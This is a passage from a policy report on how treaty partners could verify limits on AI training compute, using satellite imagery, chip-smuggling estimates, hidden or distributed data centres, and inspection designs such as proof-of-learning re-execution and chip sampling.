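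Horinger's capacity was 7% of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Memphis. Epoch AI has since raised its figure for Colossus 2 from 1.11 million to 1.475 million H100-equivalents, which lowers that percentage to about 5.5%.

The range is wide, but even at its low end the site is large enough to need monitoring under a limit of 10^26 FLOP. If each H100-equivalent delivers 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, 81,000 of them would reach the limit in about 36 days. The low end of the range would take 80 days and the high end 20.

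The chip type is the weakest part of the estimate, because the researchers inferred it from sales. Horinger uses about 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent, compared with 0.85 kW at Colossus 2, because Huawei's chips are less efficient. If Huawei had filled the same buildings with smuggled Nvidia chips of the kind used at Colossus 2, the cooling towers would look the same, but 170 MW would support about 200,000 H100-equivalents, well above the top of the range.

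Cottier and Bye also relied on public Chinese sources. They learned from a local government announcement when one building had passed its completion checks, and Huawei's documents describe servers meant for training and running large models. Even the clearing of the land, in October 2023, followed an official ceremony. Horinger is therefore good evidence that analysts can measure a known site from outside, but weaker evidence that they could find a secret one. Anyone watching the site would still have had 20 months' warning, since the first building did not start running until June 2025.

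The researchers searched the main Chinese data centre hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or exceed Horinger. They could have missed a site outside those hubs.

### How much of the world's AI hardware observers have located

Koopmanschap and Barten used an earlier version of the catalogue, which covered buildings with about 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Coverage has since grown quickly, reaching 44% of global AI computing capacity across 86 sites in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On 3 December Epoch AI put coverage at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide because Epoch AI has to estimate the world total from company earnings, analysts' figures and media reports.

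The older figure counts chips and the newer ones measure computing capacity, so they are not strictly comparable. Even so, coverage roughly tripled while Epoch AI expanded its research, which suggests that many of the missing chips were in ordinary buildings that no one had yet examined. The catalogue prioritises large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. It also misses many sites below 100 MW, which could add up to a significant share of the total. Some chips are not in any data centre yet, because several months can pass between sale and use.

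Researchers know more about who owns the chips than about where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips, or 78%, to an owning company. Another 1.12 million were in China, and 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the computing capacity that Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025.

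Epoch AI estimates who owns Nvidia's chips by dividing up Nvidia's sales, using the company's remarks to investors, analysts' estimates and what each large customer spends on equipment. Nobody followed the chips themselves to their buyers. The method shows roughly how many chips Microsoft owns, but it would not reveal that 10,000 of them had gone missing.

For a verifier, the number of unlocated chips matters more than the percentage. If analysts located 99% of the 20.2 million chips, about 200,000 would remain, enough for 20 clusters of 10,000. Each cluster could reach 10^26 FLOP within a year if its chips matched the H100. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner and leave around a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster, but it doesn't show whether such a cluster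 exists. The next section covers how large a hidden cluster could grow before someone noticed.

Outside observers can also see less in some countries than in others. In a chart of computing capacity by country, staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat Epoch AI's Chinese figures as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China discloses little. They left China out of their chart of planned sites. An American verifier would therefore start with little information about China, the country it would most want to check, while China could read American permits online.

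### Smuggled chips as a test of customs and financial data

A verifier could also follow the trade in chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a database that uses customs and production data to estimate how AI chips are distributed around the world. But customs records cover only what traders declare. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the smuggling that followed tests how well governments can track chips that someone wants to hide.

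Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total computing capacity. The estimate combines the results of two methods, one counting chips that left the legal supply chain and the other estimating sales on China's grey market. The researchers ran thousands of simulations for each method, with different values for the uncertain inputs.

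| Method | What went into it | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Alleged cases, adjusted for false claims and undetected smuggling | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Resale | Number of sellers × chips sold by each, adjusted for deals without a middleman | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined | Weighted blend, with more weight on diversion | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

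The diversion estimate starts from about 282,000 H100-equivalents in court cases and press investigations. Two cases make up nearly 90% of that. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers to a front company that passed them on to China. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to press reports, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. No court has ruled on most of the allegations, and the Megaspeed chips may never have reached China.

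The researchers then had to guess what share of smuggling is detected. They chose a median of about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. They give a range of 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a footnote. If 200,000 of the alleged chips really reached China, the implied total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 2 million at 10%.

The resale estimate relied on reporters who had contacted sellers in China. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and the New York Times nearly 100. In the simulations, each seller handled between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and more during the months in 2025 when the United States also restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China.

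Other estimates are similar. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, put the total at 452,000 H100-equivalents. This agreement provides less support than independent estimates would, because both that figure and Epoch AI's resale method build on an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. Epoch AI's researchers also acknowledge that averaging the two methods narrowed their final range.

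Trade and financial records exposed some very large diversions, but often after the chips had gone. Even the low end of the estimate, 290,000 H100-equivalents, is more than three times Horinger's capacity. A similar failure occurred further up the supply chain. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that about 3 million dies, the pieces of silicon inside chips, reached Huawei from TSMC through a proxy.

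Chips might be easier to track under an agreement between rivals. Selling these chips is legal within China, so the United States gets no help from the Chinese authorities. A treaty could require both sides to register chips and report losses. Nvidia had to check Megaspeed's sites to count the chips there, and chips that report their own location could reduce the need for such visits. Governments may also already know more than the public does. The US Commerce Department had put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the front company long before the indictment became public.

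### Who uses the chips, and for what

Outside observers can find a data centre and identify its owner without knowing who uses it. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing capacity from cloud companies, and the arrangement for any one building is often secret. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) lists Google's own AI laboratory as the user of that site but marks this as speculative. In China even the owner may be uncertain. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a site with 123,000 H100-equivalents and says that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, "possibly" owns and uses the chips. Epoch AI estimates how much computing capacity individual developers use, but only for five companies, none of them Chinese.

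A chip's user may also be in another country. Chinese companies can generally rent chips in foreign data centres under current American rules, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes these rentals. A verifier that counted every chip in China would miss a Chinese training run in Malaysia. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses computing power unless cloud companies have to identify their customers.

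It is harder still to learn what the chips are doing. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images better for tracking construction than operations, since a finished building changes little from outside. Moving fans show that the equipment is running, but not whether it is training a new model or answering users' questions, and an agreement with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP depends on that difference. Images also cannot show whether a developer has reported a training run, tested the model or followed any other training rule.

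Companies sometimes disclose what hardware they used to train a model. The Chinese delivery company Meituan said that it had trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* considers whether this claim is technically plausible. Observers can't rely on such announcements to detect training runs that a company wants to conceal.

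### Human sources, intercepted messages and cyber intelligence

People inside a project can reveal its purpose. In September 2026 TechNode (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The sources said DeepSeek intends to use the chips to run its models for users and currently has no plans to train models on them.

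Observers could test part of this account with satellite images. Epoch AI expects about 76,000 chips of the same type at Horinger to need 135 MW, so 160,000 would need roughly 285 MW and a lot of cooling equipment. Images could not confirm how DeepSeek plans to use the chips, and even if the stated plan is true, DeepSeek could later use them for training.

Leaked documents can reveal more. Tech Buzz China analyses a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, discusses the company's computing infrastructure and model training in unusually specific terms. Because the transcript records what Liang chose to tell a particular audience, Tech Buzz China compared his technical claims with company disclosures, research papers and supply-chain data.

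A whistleblower could tell a verifier whether a forbidden run took place, how large it was and who approved it. But a state running a secret project would choose its staff carefully, could punish anyone who talked, and could divide the work so that few people knew the size of the whole run. A defection exposed Iraq's biological weapons programme, but verifiers cannot control when one will happen.

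Intercepted messages and cyber intelligence could answer some of the same questions. An agency with access to a developer's network might read the training code, the cluster's job schedule or the staff's internal messages, and learn which model was in training and perhaps how many operations the run had used. A secret project could protect itself by disconnecting its network from the outside. Koopmanschap and Barten include signals and cyber intelligence among the ways to find hidden sites, but do not estimate how small a site these methods could detect, because concealment can suppress the signals both depend on.

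We cannot tell from the public record how well these methods work, because intelligence agencies hide their successes as well as their failures. ChinaTalk can only hope that the United States secretly maintains a credible estimate of China's computing power. There is reason for caution, since the United States has both underestimated and overestimated Iraq's weapons programmes.

Secret evidence is also hard to use. A government that learned of a forbidden training run from a spy or a hacked network might have to expose its source to prove the accusation. If it kept the source secret, the accused state could deny the accusation, and other governments might have little evidence beyond satellite images of a building.

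## Estimates of how large a hidden AI project could stay

No state is publicly known to have hidden an AI data centre from a treaty partner, so researchers have used models to estimate how large a secret project could grow before a rival noticed. Each model relies on assumptions that nobody has tested at full scale.

### Why the search for hidden chips fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten divide policing an agreement into three jobs: watching known chips, steering new chips into monitored sites, and finding undeclared chips. They then examine how each job changes as the compute threshold falls and a violation needs fewer chips.

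Watching known chips becomes more expensive but still works, because monitoring covers every chip individually and inspectors can cut a site's power as a last resort. Controlling where new chips go also works while only a few factories can make them, since governments could halt production if they lost track of the chips. Finding undeclared chips becomes harder, because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings and there are far more buildings to check. The next table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's assessment for owners who are not trying to hide.

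| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Can satellites pick it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Mostly yes |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | Rarely |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container | No |

The first two rows differ because cooling towers of this kind are economical only above about 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres, so a row of towers beside it looks unusual.

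Electricity records become less useful as data centres get smaller. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 MW (cited by Koopmanschap and Barten). A small team could check the data centres above 10 MW, although it would have to distinguish them from smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, which also draw a steady 10 MW. Millions of ordinary businesses draw about 0.1 MW, so a data centre of that size is hard to identify from its electricity use.

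Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that an owner actively hiding a site could keep a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents secret, though they expect the upper end to be difficult to conceal. This estimate is a judgement rather than a model output, and they list concealment among the questions that need more study.

### Where the 10 MW limit comes from

The claim that satellites reliably find sites above 10 MW goes back to one piece of software, Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025). According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its test and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The test included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true limit could be anywhere in that range. The cooling-tower figures also make a limit of 5 to 10 MW plausible.

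A verifier who searches a whole country also needs to know how often the software mistakes another building for a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten give no figure for this. If the software wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of 10 million buildings would produce 10,000 false alarms, and analysts would have to check each one against other evidence. They treat their result as proof that data centres of this size can be detected, but say that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller ones.

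Newer chips do more computing per megawatt. With hardware as efficient as Colossus 2's, a 10 MW site would match nearly 12,000 H100s and could reach 10^26 FLOP in about eight months at the slower training rate used earlier. So a site just small enough for satellites to miss could break the agreement within a year, even at this lenient threshold.

### How algorithmic progress shrinks the target

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses an estimate that better algorithms have tripled the efficiency of the main stage of training each year, but assumes that efficiency would grow by 50% a year if a treaty restricted AI research.

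Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP today and a cheat wants to train it in 290 days, which requires 10,000 H100s. Each year the number of chips falls by the same factor as the compute:

| Years from now | Chips if efficiency triples yearly | Server power | Chips if it grows 50% yearly | Server power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 13 MW | 10,000 | 13 MW |
| 1 | 3,300 | 4.3 MW | 6,700 | 8.5 MW |
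| 2 | 1,100 | 1.4 MW | 4,400 | 5.7 MW |
| 3 | 370 | 0.5 MW | 3,000 | 3.8 MW |
| 4 | 120 | 0.2 MW | 2,000 | 2.5 MW |

At the faster rate, the site would be close to the size of a single container after four years. At the slower rate, it would still have more than 1,000 chips after five years, but it would drop below 10 MW within the first year. The 50% figure is less certain, because Rahman chose it after corresponding with the people who drafted a proposed treaty, and no one has measured how much such a treaty would slow research.

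Slower progress has a second effect, which helps the cheat. A very long training run is normally pointless because a rival can start later, use better chips and methods, and still finish first. Rahman uses a formula for the longest run worth starting:

T = 1 ÷ (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. T is about four and a half months at today's rates and 740 days under Rahman's assumptions for a world with a treaty. At the two training rates used earlier, one cluster of 2,200 to 3,900 H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in 740 days, and its servers would draw only 3 to 5 MW. Satellites don't have a good record of detecting clusters that small.

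Rahman points out that a longer project also gives whistleblowers, inspectors and financial investigators more time to find it, and expects this risk to push cheats towards shorter runs.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, says a training threshold works only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and all models below the threshold are safe. Algorithmic progress makes both conditions less likely to hold.

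### Underwater and underground data centres

A state might try to hide a data centre from satellites. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers whether a state could train a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed.

Existing underwater data centres are far smaller than the cluster that Teague and colleagues considered, which would need 150 to 200 MW. Microsoft kept 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, using 0.24 MW, and ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander runs commercial modules off Hainan and a partly submerged site near Shanghai, which was operating at 2.3 MW in May 2026.

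They found that neither power nor cooling would stop a project hidden on the seabed. Undersea cables already carry gigawatts, and seawater removes heat well. The main difficulty is repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Technicians often fix such faults by hand, for example by unplugging a network part and plugging it back in or by cleaning an optical connector, which nobody can do inside a sealed capsule on the seabed.

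Microsoft's underwater servers give only limited reason to think that a hidden AI data center could run without repairs. Fewer than 1% of the servers failed in two years, about one-eighth of the rate on land, probably because the capsule held dry nitrogen and no one bumped into the equipment. But the servers did not contain AI chips, and the nitrogen would not prevent faults in the optical links between chips. A state could install many spare parts and connections instead of making repairs. Teague and colleagues think this would be very expensive and delay the training run considerably, so only a rich state that valued secrecy above everything else would try it.

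An undersea site would be most visible during construction. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, and the shipyards with the skills to make large pressure vessels are few and well known. About 60 ships worldwide lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables a large site needs. Satellites can monitor the yards and track the ships, but this would not reveal the site if the owner had laid the cable before monitoring began or if the work resembled an ordinary commercial project. Repairs would then provide another chance to detect it, because ships would have to keep returning to the same place.

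A finished site would be much harder to find. Teague and colleagues calculate that in most open coastal waters its heat would warm the surface by less than the temperature varies naturally. Its transformers would hum steadily, but a listening device would probably have to be within 5 to 20 km to detect them. A state's territorial waters extend 22 km from its coast, so the verifier would need permission or a covert mission to place one that close. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequency, and the verifier might need an underwater drone with sonar to distinguish the site from them. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and the one for loudness could be off by 15 decibels either way.

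There is much less public research on underground sites. Teague and colleagues consider them a more likely form of evasion than underwater sites, because technicians could reach the equipment. They see even fewer obstacles to using data centres in ordinary industrial buildings, where deliveries and staff attract little attention. Both kinds of site may be easier to detect than an underwater one once they are running, but the comparison is brief and includes no estimates of size or probability.

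Koopmanschap and Barten add that seismic sensors can pick up vibrations from underground cooling equipment. The sensors have to be close to the site, so inspectors could use them to confirm a suspicion but not to search a country, and damping could weaken the signal. An underground cluster of 100,000 H100s would need about 150 MW or more and would have to release that energy as heat, so larger sites would still be harder to hide. However, nobody has published a detection limit for underground sites comparable to the 10 MW figure for buildings.

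### Training spread over many small sites

A cheater could also avoid needing a large site by using distributed training. Computers in different places each train a copy of the same model on different data and periodically combine their results over the internet. Older methods needed connections thousands of times faster than a household's, but newer ones exchange far less data.

Rahman, who works at MIRI, modelled this threat against the institute's own treaty proposal. That proposal would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require registration of every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. In the model, a developer keeps each site at or below the registration limit, links the sites with ordinary internet connections, and has up to two years. Rahman then calculated the cheapest network that would exceed three thresholds:

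| FLOP | Rule with this threshold | Sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent run in one efficient cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | MIRI's proposed ban | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The last column shows how good the resulting model would be. Copies that train separately drift apart, so combining them wastes some of the work. Each small site also has too little memory for a model of the ideal size. Because of these losses, a run of 10^26 FLOP would break the rule but produce a model no better than one that an efficient cluster could train with about a fifth of the compute.

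The largest network would also need about 75,000 chips, while a single cluster would need 2,200 to 3,900 to do the run in the same two years. Spreading out a run of this size avoids a conspicuous building but takes roughly 20 to 35 times as many chips, so a chip register is more likely to expose it. The penalty is much smaller at 10^25 FLOP, where distributed training costs only about three times as much as using a single cluster. Distributed training is therefore a more serious problem for strict agreements than for a limit of 10^26 FLOP.

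The model's weakest step is extrapolating from small experiments to much larger training runs. Its main efficiency factors come from experiments on AI models with at most 16 billion weights, trained as at most 16 copies. The largest real run of this kind that Rahman found, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about one two-hundredth of 10^26. Rahman considers the finding that such networks can pass current thresholds robust, but the exact figures above 10^26 very uncertain. The model also assumes that the cheater has enough good data. It could also underestimate such networks in some respects, since Covenant-72B compressed its updates more successfully than the original model had predicted.

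Watching internet traffic would probably not reveal such a network. The traffic is encrypted, and Rahman calculates that each site in a run above 10^25 FLOP needs less bandwidth than an average American household connection provides. *The Closing Window* also doubts that internet providers could catch a competent adversary. Rahman has more confidence in chip registers, whistleblower programmes and conventional intelligence work.

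In response, *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds a memory limit to MIRI's proposal. Owners would have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI calculates that this would nearly double the cost of secretly training a leading model and require five times as many sites. The limit may be less effective at 10^26 FLOP, because the cheapest network in Rahman's report already stays within it.

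MIRI concludes that such an operation would very probably be discovered, because it would involve tens of thousands of sites, each with technicians who set up and repair the machines and could report it. An inspector who found one site might also find evidence of the others. This argument is convincing for the largest networks but weak for a network of 34 sites, which a small and loyal team could maintain. *The Closing Window* suggests lowering the size limit for unmonitored clusters, but warns that this would make tracking harder and more intrusive.

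### A secret project with 500,000 chips

A state could also set aside a large stock of chips before an agreement begins. This possibility is central to *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The scenario describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans in every way, until 2040. The group presents this "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction.

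In one branch of the scenario, a secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half are used for AI research and development. The secret project therefore has about 0.25% of the total and 0.5% of the amount used for research.

The scenario's supplement on covert projects estimates that China could divert chips amounting to 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that China began a year before the deal and that the United States applied the plan's policies competently. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers the project later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the group's similar estimate that the two governments could track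 down 98.5% of existing chips.

These numbers are plausible because Epoch AI's estimate of how many chips smugglers have already brought into China is of a similar size. But running that many chips in secret is harder than acquiring them. With hardware as efficient as Colossus 2's, a stock of 500,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 425 MW, more than 40 times the power draw at which satellites reliably spot a single building.

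The scenario does not depend entirely on finding the hidden project, because it predicts that the project would be slow. AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of open research questions that Thomas Larsen published the day after the scenario, estimates that a tenfold cut in research compute would slow the "intelligence explosion" sixfold (80% confidence interval 3.5 to 8). In an intelligence explosion, AI systems do AI research and so speed up their own improvement.

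The secret project has 200 times less research compute, equivalent to 2.3 successive tenfold cuts. If each tenfold cut slowed progress about sixfold, the project would need about 60 years (6^2.3), with a range of about 18 to 120, to match what the whole world could do in one year at full speed. The sixfold estimate is uncertain and describes only a single tenfold cut, so this is a large extrapolation. Larsen writes that better knowledge of the current rate of software progress would remove most of the uncertainty.

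A slow research programme can still break a limit on training. Even at the slower training rate, 500,000 H100-equivalents would pass 10^26 FLOP in about six days. A verifier enforcing that threshold would have failed, even if the project never came close to superintelligence. The scenario's ratio is therefore reassuring only if the agreement aims to stop a rival from reaching superintelligence first.

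The main objection is that a secret project could copy every advance instead of making its own discoveries, because Plan A would make all AI research public. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after about five years the project could do with its chips what would have taken 200 times as many at the start. If efficiency grew by 50% a year, this would take about 13 years, which is longer than the scenario's delay.

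The proposed solution is to restrict algorithmic progress heavily and let legal projects advance mainly by using more chips, because a cheat can copy an algorithm but not a data centre. One reader asked what would stop the secret project from developing the forbidden algorithms itself. The argument that progress would be slow covers that case, provided that the work needs a lot of compute. It does not cover a cheat that stole the weights of a leading model, which would skip years of work, or one that trained its own model on the answers of a better one, which could catch up part of the way. Larsen lists both as problems that need more research.

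Adding legal chips makes a secret project relatively smaller while the agreement lasts, but it also makes the race faster if the agreement collapses. Larsen cites Tom Davidson's criticism that Plan A would build up "dry tinder", a huge stock of computing power that governments could quickly redirect to the forbidden research. Larsen suggests a version of the plan that limits chips instead, which would also be easier to enforce.

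The authors are very confident that no secret project would remain by 2040, but their confidence depends on lie detectors and on AI systems that can audit a site without revealing its secrets, neither of which is ready for this use. They are less sure what would happen without these tools, but think a project of this size would probably still be discovered. Larsen adds that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

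## Designs for inspecting data centres, chip factories and developers

Inspectors inside a data centre can count its chips and find out what they are doing, which satellites cannot do. No agreement yet gives one state the right to inspect another's data centres, so most of the evidence on inspections comes from proposed designs. The closest existing practice is the work of outside evaluators inside AI companies.

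### A visit to a declared data centre

Suppose a state has declared a site with 100,000 H100s in 12,500 servers. The state says that over the past year the site trained one model, using 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and otherwise answered customers' questions. The inspectors want to know whether the site also did an undeclared training run above 10^26 FLOP.

Inspection designs start with an inventory of chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full treaty text for MIRI. Each state would list the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of its chips and how they are connected, and update the list every 90 days. Inspectors would count the racks and compare a random selection of serial numbers with the list. This would reveal chips that the owner has sold or moved, and undeclared racks in a declared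 building. Serial numbers would also make it harder to show the same chips at two sites. But a count can't show how the owner uses the chips, or detect chips in undeclared buildings.

Cameras and seals cover the time between visits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes cameras mainly to make sure that declared chips stay where they are. Inspectors would also seal the server cabinets and their own instruments, much as the IAEA uses more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. A broken seal shows that someone opened a cabinet but not what they did there, and the owner can change the software without opening the cabinet.

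A network tap is an off-chip device that copies the data chips send each other. With current methods, chips exchange far more data when they train a model together than when they answer questions, so a tap could expose training in a hall that supposedly serves customers. Baker and colleagues want software to confirm from this traffic that the cluster did only the declared work, but they list this as an unsolved problem. A tap on the cables between servers also misses traffic among the eight chips inside each server.

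Power meters are simpler and reveal less. They can show that supposedly idle chips were working hard, but other heavy work may use as much power as training. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, it is difficult to identify the type of work from power readings when a state is trying to deceive the inspectors. Temporary access to the owner's code might help, because inspectors could record the power patterns of known programs and compare later readings with them.

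Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical by limiting the connections between chips. In one example from the same report, groups of 128 chips have fast connections to each other but slow ones to everything else. The slow connections can carry text to and from users but not the much larger updates that training requires. This needs only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors never see the code. However, the distributed training methods described in the previous section exchange far less data, so they would weaken such a limit. The draft treaty would ban research into new methods of this kind, but developers could still use the published ones.

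### Re-running a sample of the work

To check whether the declared training run really happened as described, inspectors can repeat parts of it. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adapted a technique called proof of learning for this purpose. It would work as follows:

1. During training, the owner saves the code and settings, the data in the order the model processed them, and regular copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints.
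2. The owner gives the inspectors a hash of each item. A hash is a short code computed from a file. It does not reveal the contents, but the owner cannot later swap the file without producing a different hash.
3. The inspectors choose some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints.
4. The owner loads these checkpoints, and the data used between them, onto a trusted cluster. This is a set of chips that both sides have examined, with no outside connection and no permanent storage.
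5. The cluster checks the hashes, repeats the training from the first checkpoint of each pair, and compares the result with the second. It allows for small differences, because hardware never repeats a training run exactly, and reports only a pass or a fail.

Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original. If a tenth of the segments between checkpoints were false, a random sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one false segment. The computing needed to repeat those 30 segments depends on how often the owner saved the model. The next table shows this for the declared run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming a model with a trillion weights and the slower training rate used earlier.

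| Checkpoints | Storage for the weights | Time to repeat 30 segments on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 petabytes | 260 days |
| 10,000 | 20 petabytes | 26 days |
| 100,000 | 200 petabytes | 2.6 days |

Frequent checkpoints make the inspection faster but increase storage costs, and most training methods require saving more than the weights. Shavit expects developers to accept a 1% increase in their training costs much more readily than a 20% increase.

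The main technical weakness is that an owner could forge a training history that passes the test, for instance by reporting one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. Inspectors could prevent this by requiring every run to start from random weights produced by an agreed generator. They could also require the owner to submit hashes of the data and settings before training starts, so that the owner cannot change them later to fit the result. Hashing the data in advance is harder with some forms of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own training data.

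Researchers have fooled the original proof-of-learning test. A state would be a harder opponent, because it knows the true training history and might use more computing power for the forgery than for the original run. Shavit could not offer a provably secure test, and Baker and colleagues still listed the problem as open in 2025. Inspectors do have an advantage, because the owner must commit to its account of the training before it knows which tests they will use.

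### Accounting for the rest of the year

Even a perfect re-execution confirms only the declared work. To rule out other large runs, inspectors add up the work they have confirmed and compare it with the most the site could have done.

In a year, 100,000 chips provide 876 million chip-hours. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million of them at the slower training rate and 40 million at the faster one. At the faster rate, the owner could fit an illegal run into 4.5% of the year. If inspectors also want to catch an owner who does half the run at a hidden site, they can leave only about 2.3% of the inspected site's time unexplained, including repairs and idle periods.

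The owner could also understate how efficiently its chips work. At 40% of peak speed, the site can perform about 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. If the owner claimed that its software reached only 36%, it could hide about 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for an illegal run. It would report that a job took ten hours when it took nine, and use the tenth hour for something else. A power meter would not reveal this, because the chips would be busy for all ten hours.

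Inspectors therefore need their own estimate of how fast the declared work could have run. Making that estimate is another open problem that Baker and colleagues list. Timing the repeated segments on the trusted cluster would help, but a cluster of 1,000 chips loses less time to communication between chips than one of 100,000.

### Shavit's scheme: chips that keep a record

Shavit proposed that the chips themselves record traces of their work for inspectors to sample. The scheme combines an on-chip mechanism with physical inspection.

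The chip's built-in software pauses the chip at random moments, on average once every ten days in Shavit's calculations, and copies the model weights in the chip's memory to the owner's storage. A large model is spread over many chips, so each copy contains only part of it. The software also computes a hash of the copy and either stores the hash on the chip or sends it to a trusted server. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each copy was made.

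Inspectors later select chips at random, check each one's serial number, read its stored hashes, and look for signs of tampering. The owner must then produce the weights that match each hash and the training history that led to them, which the inspectors test by re-execution. Since nobody could plausibly arrive at the same weights by chance, a genuine history shows which training run the chip took part in and how large that run was.

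Chips could also send these records remotely. But Shavit assumes that a state with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its security, and that most such attacks leave physical damage that an inspector could find. Inspectors would therefore still need to examine some chips in person. To keep foreign inspectors out of the data centre, the owner could remove the storage drives from the selected servers and take the servers to a neutral site.

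### How many chips to sample

If a fraction f of the chips took part in a violation and inspectors examine n random chips, the probability of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the chips broke the rules, a random sample of 300 would have a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, chance of including at least one of them. For a state with a million H100s, that 1% would be 10,000 chips, enough to break the limit within a year. A sample of 300 would give the same chance of detection for a state with ten million chips, provided that 1% of them still broke the rules.

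The formula depends on several assumptions:

- The register is complete. Inspectors can never select a chip that the owner has hidden.
- The selection is random, and the owner cannot replace the selected chips before the inspectors see them.
- Every chip that took part carries evidence that the inspectors will recognise. If only half of them do, the probability falls from 95% to 78%.
- The evidence survives until the inspection.

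Shavit's full formula accounts for chips that have not yet recorded anything. At one recording every ten days, about 95% of the chips in a run would have made at least one after 30 days. Recordings from before the run crosses the legal limit are not incriminating, so the scheme guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the limit.

Changing the size of the cluster does not help a cheating developer much. If it uses fewer chips for longer, inspectors get more chances to sample them, and Shavit calculates that the probability of detection falls by less than 5%. If it uses more chips for a shorter time, a smaller share of them record anything, but more chips are involved. If a site with 1.1 million H100s ran twice the limit of 10^26 FLOP, the incriminating half would take under three days and only about 23% of the chips would record it, but sampling 12 random chips would still give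 a 95% chance of detection.

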